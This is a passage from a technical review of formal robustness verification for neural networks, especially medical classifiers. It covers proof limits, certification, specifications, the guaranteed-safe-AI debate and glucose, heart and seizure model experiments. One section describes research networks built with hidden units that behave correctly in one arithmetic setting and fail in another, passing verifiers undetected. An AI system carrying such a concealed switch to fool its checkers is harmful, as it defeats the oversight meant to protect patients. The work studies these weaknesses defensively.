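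In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied how loose the bounds from such methods are on ordinary networks. They showed that the methods in a large family, including interval bounds, CROWN and DeepPoly, replace each ReLU separately with a convex shape that contains its graph. The tightest such shape for a single ReLU is a triangle, so no method in the family can give a tighter bound than using triangles everywhere and solving the resulting optimisation problem exactly.

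They then computed that best possible bound on networks for handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, using more than 22 years of processor time. It was only slightly better than the bounds from an existing fast method. The smallest successful attacks were consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the radius the fast method could prove safe. The true safe radius lies somewhere in that gap, and improving the methods within this family will not locate it.

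This barrier applies to only one family of verification methods. It arises because each triangle bounds a single unit separately, using only the sum going into that unit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it with a tighter description of a single unit, and reports a fast algorithm that outperforms the best possible triangle-based one. Branch and bound also overcomes the barrier, because every split replaces a triangle with an exact line. Splitting takes time, however, so the problem is again computation rather than loose bounds.

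Interval arithmetic has a stricter limit. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider points spaced two units apart on a line, with alternating labels. A network with one hidden layer can classify these points robustly within a radius of 1, which reaches the midpoints between them. But interval arithmetic cannot prove this full robustness for any ReLU network, even with only three points. For a smaller radius α, the proof still fails for every network with one hidden layer once there are 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), which is nine points for α = 0.5.

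The cause is the same as in the two-pixel example, since a function that goes up and then down has to subtract one unit from another. But the three-point theorem assumes that proof must extend right up to the midpoints. Earlier theorems that Mirman and colleagues cite show that interval-friendly networks with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous function, so if there is a gap between the classes, a suitable network exists, although the theorems do not provide a way to train it.

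### Training a network to be verifiable, and what it costs

Ordinary training raises the margin at each training image, whereas verifiable training raises the verifier's lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. Verifiable training tends to produce weights that keep the intervals narrow and leave few ReLUs unstable. Salman and colleagues note that exact verification with mixed-integer programming is fast on networks trained this way and much slower on normally trained ones.

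Another approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. Most of this work measures the input change by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. Suppose the X-ray with a margin of 1.7 goes into a network whose margin can change by at most 5 per unit of L2 distance. Then no alteration with an L2 norm below 1.7 / 5 = 0.34 can change the label. Once the constant is known, each certificate takes one multiplication and one comparison per label.

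The restrictions reduce accuracy, especially on harder tasks. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) trained Lipschitz-limited networks on three standard sets of small images.

| Images | Accuracy | L2 radius | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.4% | 0.3 | 95.40% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 89.1% | 0.25 | 79.54% |
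| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 57.7% | 0.141 | 35.95% |

On clothing images, the restriction barely lowers accuracy compared with ordinary networks of the same type. On photographs it lowers accuracy a great deal, although much of the loss comes from the simple fully connected design. Tobler and colleagues cite a more advanced network from 2024 that is about 30 percentage points more accurate on photographs and gives correct, certified answers for 78.1% of them at the same radius. Ordinary networks label over 95% of these photographs correctly, so even with the better design, roughly one in six of the photographs that an ordinary network labels correctly gets no correct certified answer.

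The radius is also small. An L2 distance of 0.141 allows one colour value to change by 36 levels out of 255, or all 3,072 values to change by about two thirds of a level each.

### In many dimensions, errors lie close by

Better bounds and faster search can prove a property only if it is true. When inputs have very many dimensions, a classifier with a modest error rate may have an error close to almost every input, which would leave little robustness to prove.

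Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to every pixel of an image whose pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the classifier misreads 1% of the noisy images. How far is a typical noisy image from the nearest misread one?

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, covers every possible shape of the misread set. Among all sets that contain 1% of the noisy images, the one with the fewest noisy images nearby is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. For a half-space, only the direction perpendicular to the boundary matters, and the noise in that direction is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation 0.1. To cut off 1% of a bell curve, the boundary must lie 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, which is a distance of 0.233. Half of the noisy images lie on the boundary's side of the centre, so they are within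 0.233 of an error. Every other shape does at least as badly, which gives

share of noisy images within distance r of an error ≥ Φ(r/σ − 2.33)

where Φ(u) is the share of a standard bell curve below u. At r = 0.233 the share is 50%, and at r = 0.47 it is already 99%.

The noise moves the image by about σ√n in total, where n is the number of input values. This distance grows with the size of the image, even though the number of pixels does not appear in the formula.

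| Input values | Distance moved by the noise | Half of noisy images are this close to an error | The same distance spread evenly, in grey levels per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 2.8 | 0.23 | 2.1 |
| 50,176 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 150,528 | 39 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 134,217,728 | 1,159 | 0.23 | 0.005 |

With 150,528 inputs, the noise moves the image a distance of about 39, and the classifier still classifies 99% of the noisy images correctly. Yet for half of them, a further step of 0.23 in the worst direction produces an error. A classifier can therefore look very stable under random noise and still be fragile under attack. Lowering the error rate from 1% to one in a million only roughly doubles the distance, to 0.48.

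The argument does not, however, limit how far the clean image can be from an error. Suppose the classifier misreads only the 1% of images with the most total noise. With so many pixels, total noise barely varies from image to image, so half of the noisy images lie within about 0.16 of a misread one. The clean image is still at least 39 away from any misread image. Randomized smoothing uses the same half-space reasoning to certify images, within limits described in the section on statistical guarantees.

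Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, found the same effect without any noise. They trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A perfect classifier exists, since distance from the centre is enough to separate the spheres. But they proved that if a classifier gets a fixed small share of a sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. For a 1% error rate on the unit sphere, half of all points lie within about 0.10 of an error in 500 dimensions and within about 0.006 in 150,528 dimensions. By comparison, two random points on that sphere are about 1.4 apart.

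In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi and colleagues (2018) extended the argument to images, which they treat as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel. If a class is not too concentrated in any small region of the cube, then most of its members are either mislabeled or close to an image that is. This holds for every classifier that assigns at most half of the cube to the class.

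The theorem's weak point is its assumption about density. Chest X-rays fill only part of the cube of all possible grey images. In an X-ray, neighbouring pixels have nearly the same value, and the ribs and heart are always in roughly the same place, while a random point in the cube looks like static. If that part is very thin, the density of X-rays within it is extremely high and the theorem gives no useful bound. Froese and colleagues mention the same common assumption, that real data lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

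A larger image does not by itself make a classifier more fragile. If each pixel of a 28 × 28 thumbnail is replaced with an 8 × 8 block of copies, and the classifier first averages each block, the averaging shrinks any L2 change to the large image at least eightfold. The classifier can then withstand changes eight times as large as before. Shafahi and colleagues make a similar point with enlarged handwritten digits. Large images are presumably fragile because the network uses the extra detail, which a radiologist looking for a hairline fracture also needs. It is not known how far the geometry of spheres and cubes applies to real scans.

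### Classes that overlap

A certificate requires the classifier to give every image in the perturbation set the same label, which is a problem if patients with and without the disease have very similar images. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, one that knows exactly how common each image is in each class. It is above zero whenever the same image can occur in both classes.

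Suppose a single measurement averages 0 in healthy patients and 2 in sick ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and that the groups are equally large. The best rule puts the cut-off at 1 and is right 84% of the time. For an answer to stay correct if the measurement changes by up to 0.5, a healthy patient's measurement must be below 0.5 and a sick patient's above 1.5. Only 69% of patients meet that condition, and no amount of training or computing can raise the figure.

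Zhang and Sun (2024) apply this reasoning to real data in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded Due to Bayes Errors*. They estimate that no classifier can be both correct and certified on more than 67.49% of CIFAR-10 images. The best published result they compare with, from 2023, was 62.84%. These figures are for L-infinity balls, so they cannot be compared with the 78.1% above, which is for a small L2 ball.

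The inequality holds, but the number depends on an estimate of how the classes are distributed, and nobody knows that distribution for photographs. People rarely change their mind about a photograph when each pixel changes by a grey level or two, which suggests that the classes as people see them hardly overlap at that distance. Overlap is more plausible in medicine, where an early pneumonia may look just like a harmless shadow, and the radiologists who labelled the CheXNet test images often disagreed. If the labels are uncertain, a verifier can still prove that a prediction is stable, but no classifier can be reliably correct on those images.

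### The network in the proof and the network in the hospital

All the limits so far concern a function computed with exact numbers, but a computer rounds after every step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 has one binary digit too many to be stored exactly. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The result can also depend on the order of addition, which a graphics processor may change depending on its load.

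Rounding can make a verifier's result wrong in more than one way. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found, for each of two verifiers, inputs on which a network violates a property the verifier had "proved". Zombori and colleagues (2021) built a network that triggers rounding errors inside the verifier's optimisation solver. The attack does not work on verifiers that only propagate bounds.

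*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier can be right about the ideal network while its proof fails for the network in use. Szász and colleagues took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a "detector" unit that computes a sum like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result depends on the arithmetic the computer uses, and the network switches to wrong answers under one kind. Its accuracy was 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

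Other versions detect the order in which numbers are added. On a graphics processor with PyTorch, a widely used software library, one of these networks classified 98.11% of digits correctly when it processed them in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. A manufacturer might well test in batches while a clinic submits one X-ray at a time.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on the first 100 test digits. All of them detected the network that depends on batch size, but none detected the one that depends on precision. They also all missed a network that misbehaves only under a rare order of addition, though it never misbehaved in the eight computing environments the researchers tried. Because the researchers built these networks to deceive, the experiment does not estimate how often rounding invalidates a proof for an honestly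 trained network. The results are most worrying for a hospital that gets a network from a source it does not fully trust.

A verifier could close this gap by matching the exact precision, rounding and order of addition of one fixed computer. Covering every order is probably intractable, since Szász and colleagues suspect that even finding the order with the smallest sum is NP-hard. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit. Either way, a certificate would have to specify the hardware and software along with the network, and a routine update could void it.

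Verifiers and certifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. Tobler and colleagues examined a published certifier by Leino and colleagues that uses the Lipschitz method, and found three flaws:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the program added a tiny constant at each step of its calculation. For very small weights, that constant distorted the result and made the Lipschitz constant too low. Tobler and colleagues rescaled two layers of a digit network in a way that left its behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correct and robust at an L2 radius of 1.58, and they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.
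- The program certified any output in which all the scores are equal, at every radius. Such an input lies exactly on the boundary between labels, so it is not robust at all.
- For extremely small weights, rounding made the Lipschitz constant zero, and the program then certified everything.

Another weakness in the method's design is that it approximates the Lipschitz constant from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small to be safe.

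Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what each routine must guarantee and a tool checks the proof. Their program uses exact fractions to compute an upper bound on the constant. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for the digit network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. On these networks, the share of images that were both correctly classified and certified was at most 0.22 percentage points lower than with the unverified program.

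The new certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without constant offsets, which rules out CheXNet and most other image classifiers used in medicine. Its proof also covers the classifier only as computed in exact real arithmetic. The certifier's own calculations are protected against rounding errors, but the network's are not, so the proof would not cover a hidden switch like the one Szász and colleagues built.

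## Which properties of a medical classifier can be written down

A verifier can prove only that a classifier meets the specification it is given. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues surveyed the specifications that researchers use and stressed that verification is most meaningful when the specification is good. Good specifications are scarce in medicine because nobody has a formula that defines "shows pneumonia" in terms of pixel values.

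A specification can use a second neural network to decide which images show pneumonia. A proof would then show that the classifier agrees with the second network, but both can be wrong about the same patient. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) includes specifications with learned parts like this in its ranking of approaches.

### Properties with exact statements

The properties that developers can state compare outputs with each other or with a fixed limit. None of them mentions a disease.

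| Property | Statement | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | f(x′) and f(x) have the same top label for every x′ in S(x) | Faint noise does not change an X-ray's label |
| Monotonicity | If x′ⱼ ≥ xⱼ and all other inputs are equal, then f(x′) ≥ f(x) | A higher level of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, never lowers the predicted risk of a heart attack |
| Output limit | f(x) ≤ U for every allowed x | A suggested dose never exceeds the maximum |
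| Equal treatment | f(x, a) = f(x, a′) for any two values of an attribute a | A patient's insurance type does not affect their place in the queue |

Nearly all verification research examines local robustness, an invariance property. But definitions of it vary, and *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found no consensus on what counts as robustness to attack.

To prove monotonicity, a verifier can run two copies of the network on inputs that differ in only one value and bound the difference between their outputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs, which can square the number of cases to check. Monotonicity suits inputs with a medical meaning, such as blood values or the insulin doses in the glucose models of the next section. It makes little sense for a single pixel, since a brighter pixel may belong to an infection or to a rib.

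Output limits are the easiest properties to guarantee. A programmer can add a line of code after the network that replaces any dose above a limit U with U, so the final dose never exceeds U, whatever the network computes.

In lecture slides, Seshia calls equal treatment a counterfactual property, meaning that the classifier must make the same decision as it would if an attribute such as the patient's sex were different. A network that never receives the attribute satisfies the property automatically, but it may still infer the attribute from other inputs, such as a postcode. For images, the property is hard even to state. A patient's sex affects many parts of a chest X-ray, so defining "the same X-ray with the other sex" requires a model that can redraw the image.

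The program that answers "no pneumonia" to every image has all four properties, so none of them can replace evidence of accuracy.

### Four certificates that mislead

A certificate from a sound verifier is true, but a hospital can still draw a false conclusion from it.

A network can be robust on an image and still misclassify it. Developers usually count only images where the prediction matches the dataset's label, but this helps only if the label is right. If a network is "correct and certified" on 80% of test images, and 10% of all the labels are wrong, the true figure could be as low as 70%.

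A certificate also covers only the tested image, not the next patient's. Even a second X-ray of the same person, taken a minute later, will usually differ from the first by more than ε at many pixels because the person has breathed. Each certificate is a proof, but when a paper reports that 95% of test images are certified, that figure is a statistic about a sample. A hospital could run the verifier on every new X-ray, since the Lipschitz method takes only a few milliseconds per image, but this would show only that the classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

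The perturbation set may leave out the changes that occur in clinics. Moving an image sideways by one pixel can change the values along the edge of a bone from 0.3 to 0.7, about a hundred times the common ε of 1/255. A small change in exposure that brightens every pixel by 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, also falls outside a ball with ε = 1/255, although a radiologist will read the image as before. A network certified on every image in a test set can still fail when the hospital buys a new scanner.

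Finally, the set may contain images whose correct label differs from the original's. In medicine this is the most serious of the four, because a proof that the network gives every image in the set the same label is then a proof that it mislabels at least one of them.

### A lesion inside the allowed change

CT scanners report brightness in Hounsfield units, where air is −1,000 and water is 0. Suppose a head scan shows fresh bleeding 30 units brighter than the brain around it, and software converts the range from −1,000 to 3,000 units into network inputs from 0 to 1. A 3D example in VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial for the NNV verifier, uses an ε of 0.01, which in this case would let every voxel change by up to 40 units. The perturbation set around the scan would therefore include the same scan with the bleeding erased.

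A robustness certificate guarantees that a network gives the same answer for every scan within a set distance of a given scan. Suppose that distance is large enough to include a copy of the scan with the bleeding erased. A network certified to answer "bleeding" on the original would then also answer "bleeding" on the erased copy. A network certified over the same distance to answer "no bleeding" on the erased copy would miss the bleeding in the original. A radiologist who reads both scans correctly would fail this specification.

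The danger depends on how the software scales the image. If it scales only the range from 0 to 80 units, where most brain tissue lies, the same ε allows a change of just 0.8 units, which is too small to hide the bleeding. A doctor can't interpret ε until the developer converts it into physical units.

Other perturbation sets have the same problem. A lesion of any size fits in an L-infinity ball if it is faint enough. In an L2 ball, the norm of the change is the lesion's contrast times the square root of its number of pixels, so a spot of 4 × 4 pixels with a contrast of 0.03 has a norm of 0.12, less than the radius of 0.141 that Tobler and colleagues used for small photographs. If the set allows any change to five pixels, as in some of the problems that *FOCUSBRANCH* solves, a tiny calcium deposit on a mammogram may fit at full contrast.

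An ordinary adversarial example exploits a classifier's excessive sensitivity, changing the label it assigns without changing what the image means. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the reverse problem, excessive invariance, on handwritten digits. The classifier keeps the same label even when the image's meaning has changed.

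Researchers tested a network with a proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, the label stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 0.4. One of them edited 50 digits by hand within that limit to make them look like other digits, and 40 people labelled the results. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit. The network's answer matched the people's on only 12% of the images. On 100 images edited by an automated method, the network kept the original label for 96% and agreed with people on 63%. The proof was mathematically correct, but many of the labels it guaranteed were wrong for the edited images.

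Training for robustness made a network less likely to match the new labels people gave to altered images. Among the images that people relabelled after automated changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label for 33%, while a network trained to resist such changes gave it for none.

A change of 0.4 is very large, and Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no other image task had networks robust to such large changes. They expect the same conflict on any images with small objects. Lesions are often small and can have far lower contrast than ink on paper, so in medicine the conflict may begin at a much smaller ε.

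A better measure of distance between images would not remove the difficulty. Suppose that under some distance, any two images with the same correct label were always closer together than two images with different labels. Anyone could then diagnose a new X-ray by checking whether it is nearer to a known case of pneumonia or to a known healthy case. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to prove that finding such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

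Developers can also write a specification that requires the label to change. Let g be the image of a typical nodule on a black background. For a healthy X-ray x, the network must answer "nodule" for every image x + c·g with c between 0.1 and 0.3. Only c varies, and a network that ignores nodules fails the specification. The specification covers only nodules with the shape and position of the one in g, so a developer would need many such templates.

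### Counterexamples that are not faults

A verifier can also report a fault where there is none if the set contains images with a different correct label. For example, if a permitted change makes a 0 look like a 6 and the network classifies the image as a 6, the network violates local robustness even though its classification is reasonable.

*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. In principle, a human expert would list every label that fits each counterexample, and the counterexample would be a false alarm if the network's answer was on that list. Because α,β-CROWN found thousands of counterexamples, Afzal and colleagues replaced the expert with an ensemble of other neural networks that vote. For digits, a label counted as acceptable if at least three of nine networks chose it. For the thumbnail photographs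 of CIFAR-10, the threshold was four of thirteen.

By this standard, 190 of 3,320 digit counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 photograph counterexamples (3.4%) were false alarms. The paper's headline figures of 6.9% and 1.95% match only the results for the first network and ε in each group.

The ensemble was a poor substitute for human review. Afzal and colleagues checked 695 of the digit counterexamples by hand, and their counts imply that 79 were false alarms (11.4%, although the paper gives 12.86%). The ensemble identified only 35 of the 79 and wrongly flagged 13 genuine faults as false alarms. Networks trained on the same images may well make the same mistakes.

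The researchers then changed the specification so that the verifier looked for a label that the ensemble did not consider acceptable for the original image. For the network they had checked by hand, false alarms fell to 22 of 682 counterexamples (3.2%), and the number of proofs rose from 294 to 307.

This approach would be less helpful for a pneumonia classifier, which has only two labels. If an X-ray is unclear enough for the ensemble to accept both, every possible answer satisfies the specification, so the proof guarantees nothing. A panel of radiologists could replace the ensemble, but the same problem would arise for images on which the radiologists disagree, which are the ones where a doctor most wants help. The study used no medical images, so the false alarm rate on X-rays or scans is unknown.

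### Turning scanner effects into specifications

A more promising approach starts from changes that physicists understand and that do not change the patient's diagnosis. Each model below describes a family of images with a few numbers.

| Effect | Altered value of pixel i | Free values |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | xᵢ + b | 1 |
| MRI bias field | xᵢ · (1 + c₁·u₁(i) + … + cₖ·uₖ(i)) | k |
| Gamma | xᵢ to the power γ | 1 |
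| CT beam hardening | xᵢ − c·dᵢ | 1 |

In the brightness model, every pixel changes by the same amount b. On the two-pixel network from the section on verifiers, this leaves x1 − x2 at 0.2, so neither ReLU can switch for b between −0.2 and 0.2. The margin is therefore 0.7 + 2b, with a minimum of 0.3 at b = −0.2. Interval arithmetic gives this minimum exactly if the verifier treats b as the only input, but it gave −0.1 for the box of independent changes.

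An MRI bias field is a smooth variation in brightness across the scan that occurs because the receiving coil is more sensitive in some places than in others. The patterns u₁ to uₖ are fixed smooth shapes, such as a slope from left to right, and the coefficients c set their strength. With three slopes, one along each axis, the bias field of a 3D scan has three free values, however many voxels the scan contains.

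Gamma (γ) describes the curve that a display or scanner applies to brightness. For pixel values between 0 and 1, a γ above 1 darkens the image and a γ below 1 brightens it.

Beam hardening takes more steps to describe. The X-ray beam in a CT scanner contains many energies, and bone absorbs the lower ones first. The rest of the beam passes through tissue more easily, so software that assumes a single energy tends to produce images with dark bands between dense bones. In a simple model, each measured absorption p becomes p − c·p², where c lies in a known range. Filtered back-projection, the classic reconstruction method, is linear, so the image changes by −c·d, where d is a fixed image that software can compute once by reconstructing the squared measurements. Computing d requires the scanner's raw data, which hospitals often don't keep.

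These models are useful only if they reach the verifier intact. VeriVITAL covers bias field, gamma and noise, but its example code converts each into separate lower and upper bounds for every pixel, which loses the link between pixels. For example, if γ runs from 0.8 to 1.25, a pixel with value 0.2 ranges from 0.13 to 0.28, and one with value 0.6 ranges from 0.53 to 0.66. For any single γ in this range, the two pixels differ by 0.38 to 0.41. With separate bounds, they can differ by anything from 0.25 to 0.53, so the set includes images with far more or less contrast than any allowed γ produces.

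A proof over this larger set still holds for every real gamma setting, because the set contains all the images those settings produce. But the verifier will fail to prove some true properties, and its counterexamples may be images that no scanner produces. The tutorial reduces the problem of unrealistic counterexamples by first running the network on the darkest and brightest images in the set. Real gamma settings produce both of these images, so a wrong answer on either is a fault in the network.

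VNN-LIB, the standard file format for problems in the verification competition, encourages separate bounds on each input. It gives each input number its own variable, and a typical file lists a lower and an upper bound for each. Specifying that all 50,176 pixels of an X-ray share one brightness change would take 50,175 equations, such as "pixel 2 minus pixel 1 equals 0.03". The syntax allows such equations, but many tools read only bounds on the inputs.

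The usual workaround is to give the network a new first layer that takes b as its only input and produces the image x + b. The file then needs bounds for just one variable. However, the verifier now analyses a network that has one patient's X-ray built into it and differs from the one in the clinic, so somebody has to check that the extra layer is right and generate a new one for each patient. A star set can represent the brightness family directly, with the X-ray as its anchor and a single generator that has a 1 for every pixel.

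Someone still has to decide how large b, c or γ may be, preferably by measuring real scanners. *Generative Neural Network Verification in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Johnson, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) describes a Vanderbilt University project whose first objective is a framework for such specifications, including ways to infer them automatically.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

All the properties so far concern a network's inputs and outputs. Some researchers also want to prove statements about outcomes, which are what matter to patients.

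The "guaranteed safe AI" programme proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification under the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. For a pneumonia classifier, the world model would have to include the doctor, because a pneumonia the classifier misses does much less harm if the doctor notices it.

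The case for this programme starts with the weaknesses of testing, which can miss dangerous inputs and gives results that hold only while conditions stay similar. Developers who build a world model must state their assumptions, which a regulator can then challenge. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further and call proof the only path to guaranteed control of very capable AI. They argue that anyone can easily check a proof, even one from an AI system that nobody trusts, and that AI will soon make proofs much easier to find. They want humans to keep writing the specification, with help from AI.

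Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal to drug approval, where a company must satisfy government experts before it can sell a drug. The comparison supports requiring evidence before sale, but it gives weaker support for requiring proof, because drug companies satisfy those experts with statistical evidence from clinical trials.

The main objection is that nobody can model bodies and clinics well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give as one example a medical diagnosis agent whose world model is "a model of the human body" along with environmental factors, and whose specification is that it diagnoses diseases precisely from the patient's symptoms. No such model exists, and the specification restates the goal that developers don't know how to formalise. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the particular patient that no hospital takes.

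Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) describe the same obstacle for self-driving cars in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. They write that it may be impossible even to list all the relevant features of a busy street, and that a model loose enough to cover everything would produce too many false alarms to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he likes formal verification but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

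Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires. A proof about an insulin pump might need a few equations for blood sugar and no simulation of cells. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a 1% chance of being wrong on each day, a proof about a 30-day hospital stay still holds with a probability of at least 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. They also argue that every other safety method relies on assumptions about the world, usually unstated ones.

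The last reply is right, but it does not make the assumptions true. The 74% depends on the 1%, which somebody has to estimate from clinical data, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that data. This may be good enough for a narrow device with a well-tested model, such as a pump, but for diagnosis in general the objection seems much stronger than the replies.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the provably safe programs people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover a method and convert it into ordinary code with a proof. In a small example from the recorded talk *Provably Safe AI*, software extracted the algorithm from a network that had learned to add numbers, and a proof then showed that the resulting code adds all numbers correctly. That proof relied on the exact definition of addition. Code extracted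 from a pneumonia classifier would be easier to inspect than the network, but there would still be no formula for pneumonia to check it against.

The two sides overlap more than the dispute suggests, since Seshia also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In an earlier paper, he, Sadigh and Sastry propose specifying the whole system instead of the part that recognises objects. For example, the rule that a car should keep a minimum distance from every object can be stated exactly, even though "pedestrian" can't be defined exactly. They also suggest that the system should check its assumptions while it runs.

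A hospital could already prove that its software lets the classifier move an X-ray up the radiologist's list but never remove one, and that the software sends any image outside the certified range of brightness to the radiologist without a prediction. Existing tools can easily handle these proofs because they concern short, ordinary programs. The proofs would hold even if the classifier were wrong about every patient, but a wrong classifier could still delay a sick patient's X-ray by moving others ahead of it.

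## Verification experiments on medical networks

Researchers have verified few medical networks, and most of those are far smaller than the ones hospitals use. Johnson (2024) noted in a project poster that aviation and self-driving vehicles already used formal verification, while healthcare had a gap in its use. The networks in published experiments range from a glucose model with 14 inputs to a kidney scan model with 32,768. As the number of inputs grows, the proofs take longer and cover less.

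### A glucose model with 14 inputs

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas measures their glucose every few minutes and uses a model that predicts future glucose to calculate how much insulin a pump should deliver. The pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered, so an overdose can cause a coma or death.

Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, checked whether three neural networks meet the requirement that more insulin never raises predicted glucose if everything else stays the same. Each network takes seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses from the past 30 minutes and predicts glucose an hour ahead. The basic network has two layers of eight ReLUs. The second processes glucose and insulin separately in its first layer, and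 the third also restricts the signs of its weights.

The rule is a monotonicity property, so the verifier analysed two copies of each network whose inputs differed in one insulin dose by at most 0.1 units. A mixed-integer solver then looked for the largest rise in the prediction. The specification allowed any glucose readings between 40 and 400 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), as long as consecutive readings differed by at most 25 mg/dL. One insulin dose could be up to 5 units, and the other six had to be small.

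The first two networks broke the rule, and in the worst cases an extra 0.1 units of insulin raised the predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL. But in one counterexample the glucose readings jumped up and down by 25 mg/dL every five minutes, which patients' records seldom show. Kushner and colleagues therefore replaced the free glucose readings with 10,800 real sequences from a clinical trial and varied only the insulin doses. The violations were almost as large as before.

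In one case, the patient's glucose had fallen to 43 mg/dL, below the normal minimum of 70. The second network predicted that it would be 181 mg/dL an hour later. Raising one earlier insulin dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units increased the prediction to 208. A pump that relied on this model could give insulin to a patient whose glucose was already dangerously low.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the typical error was 46 or 47 mg/dL for all three networks. The likely cause is that people take large doses of insulin just before they eat. The meal then raises their glucose, and the network learns that glucose rises after insulin. The researchers had left out sequences with a meal before the predicted reading, but meal records are often unreliable.

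The third network satisfies the rule because its training restricted the signs of its weights. First-layer weights on insulin can only be zero or negative, so more insulin cannot raise the values of those units. Weights in later layers can only be zero or positive, so more insulin cannot raise the prediction either. Whenever a training step gave a weight the wrong sign, the software set it to zero. The solver confirmed that the finished network always satisfies the rule, and its typical error was no larger than that of the unrestricted networks.

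This is probably the most useful proof about a medical network so far, since it concerns a known fact about the body and a violation could kill someone. But it covers only the direction of insulin's effect, so a forecast that glucose will stay at its current level also satisfies the rule. The third network's predictions were off by more than 20% in 39% of cases, and a model that gets the size of insulin's effect wrong can still lead to an overdose.

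Later work on glucose models also builds in known facts. *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (2025) repeats the warning that models trained only on data can learn patterns that are not causal. *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* presents a method that divides the possible inputs into regions, uses a trusted model to compute output limits for each region, and keeps the network within those limits. An artificial pancreas is one of its three test cases.

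### Heart traces and brain waves

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, trained a separate network for each of 14 heart patients to detect abnormal beats, and for each of 23 people with epilepsy to detect seizures. Each heart network takes 320 input values, a little less than a second of recording. Each seizure network takes 2,048 values, or four seconds from two pairs of electrodes. All the networks are small, with one or two layers of filters followed by a layer of 40 units.

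The researchers then simplified each trained network to make it easier to verify. They went through the layers in order, solving a linear program for each to minimize the total size of the weights. The program had to preserve the network's answers on a set of validation samples, along with the on-off state of every ReLU. Many weights became zero, so the verifier had fewer approximations to add up.

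Average accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.0% for the heart networks and fell from 85.7% to 82.5% for the seizure networks. For some perturbation sizes, the verifiers could prove robustness for up to 34 times as many heart samples as before and up to 24 times as many seizure samples.

Those multiples probably overstate the gain. Baninajjar and colleagues also simplified networks for handwritten digits, where the largest gain was 76-fold. The verifier proved robustness for one of 200 images before that simplification and for 76 afterwards. The medical multiples may also start from a base close to zero.

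The simplified digit networks became more robust as well as easier to verify. The researchers used the complete verifier Marabou on the smallest one to check, in 1,800 queries, whether a permitted change to a particular image could make the network classify it as a particular wrong digit. In 269 cases the original network could be fooled and the simplified one provably could not, and there were no cases of the reverse.

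The seizure results rest on little data. One patient's record had only 44 samples, of which a fifth, about nine, went into the test set. Accuracy fell by about three percentage points, and the robustness proofs do not show whether the extra errors were missed seizures or false alarms. A clinic would probably want to know that before accepting lower accuracy in exchange for provable robustness.

### Chest X-rays and skin photographs at 28 × 28 pixels

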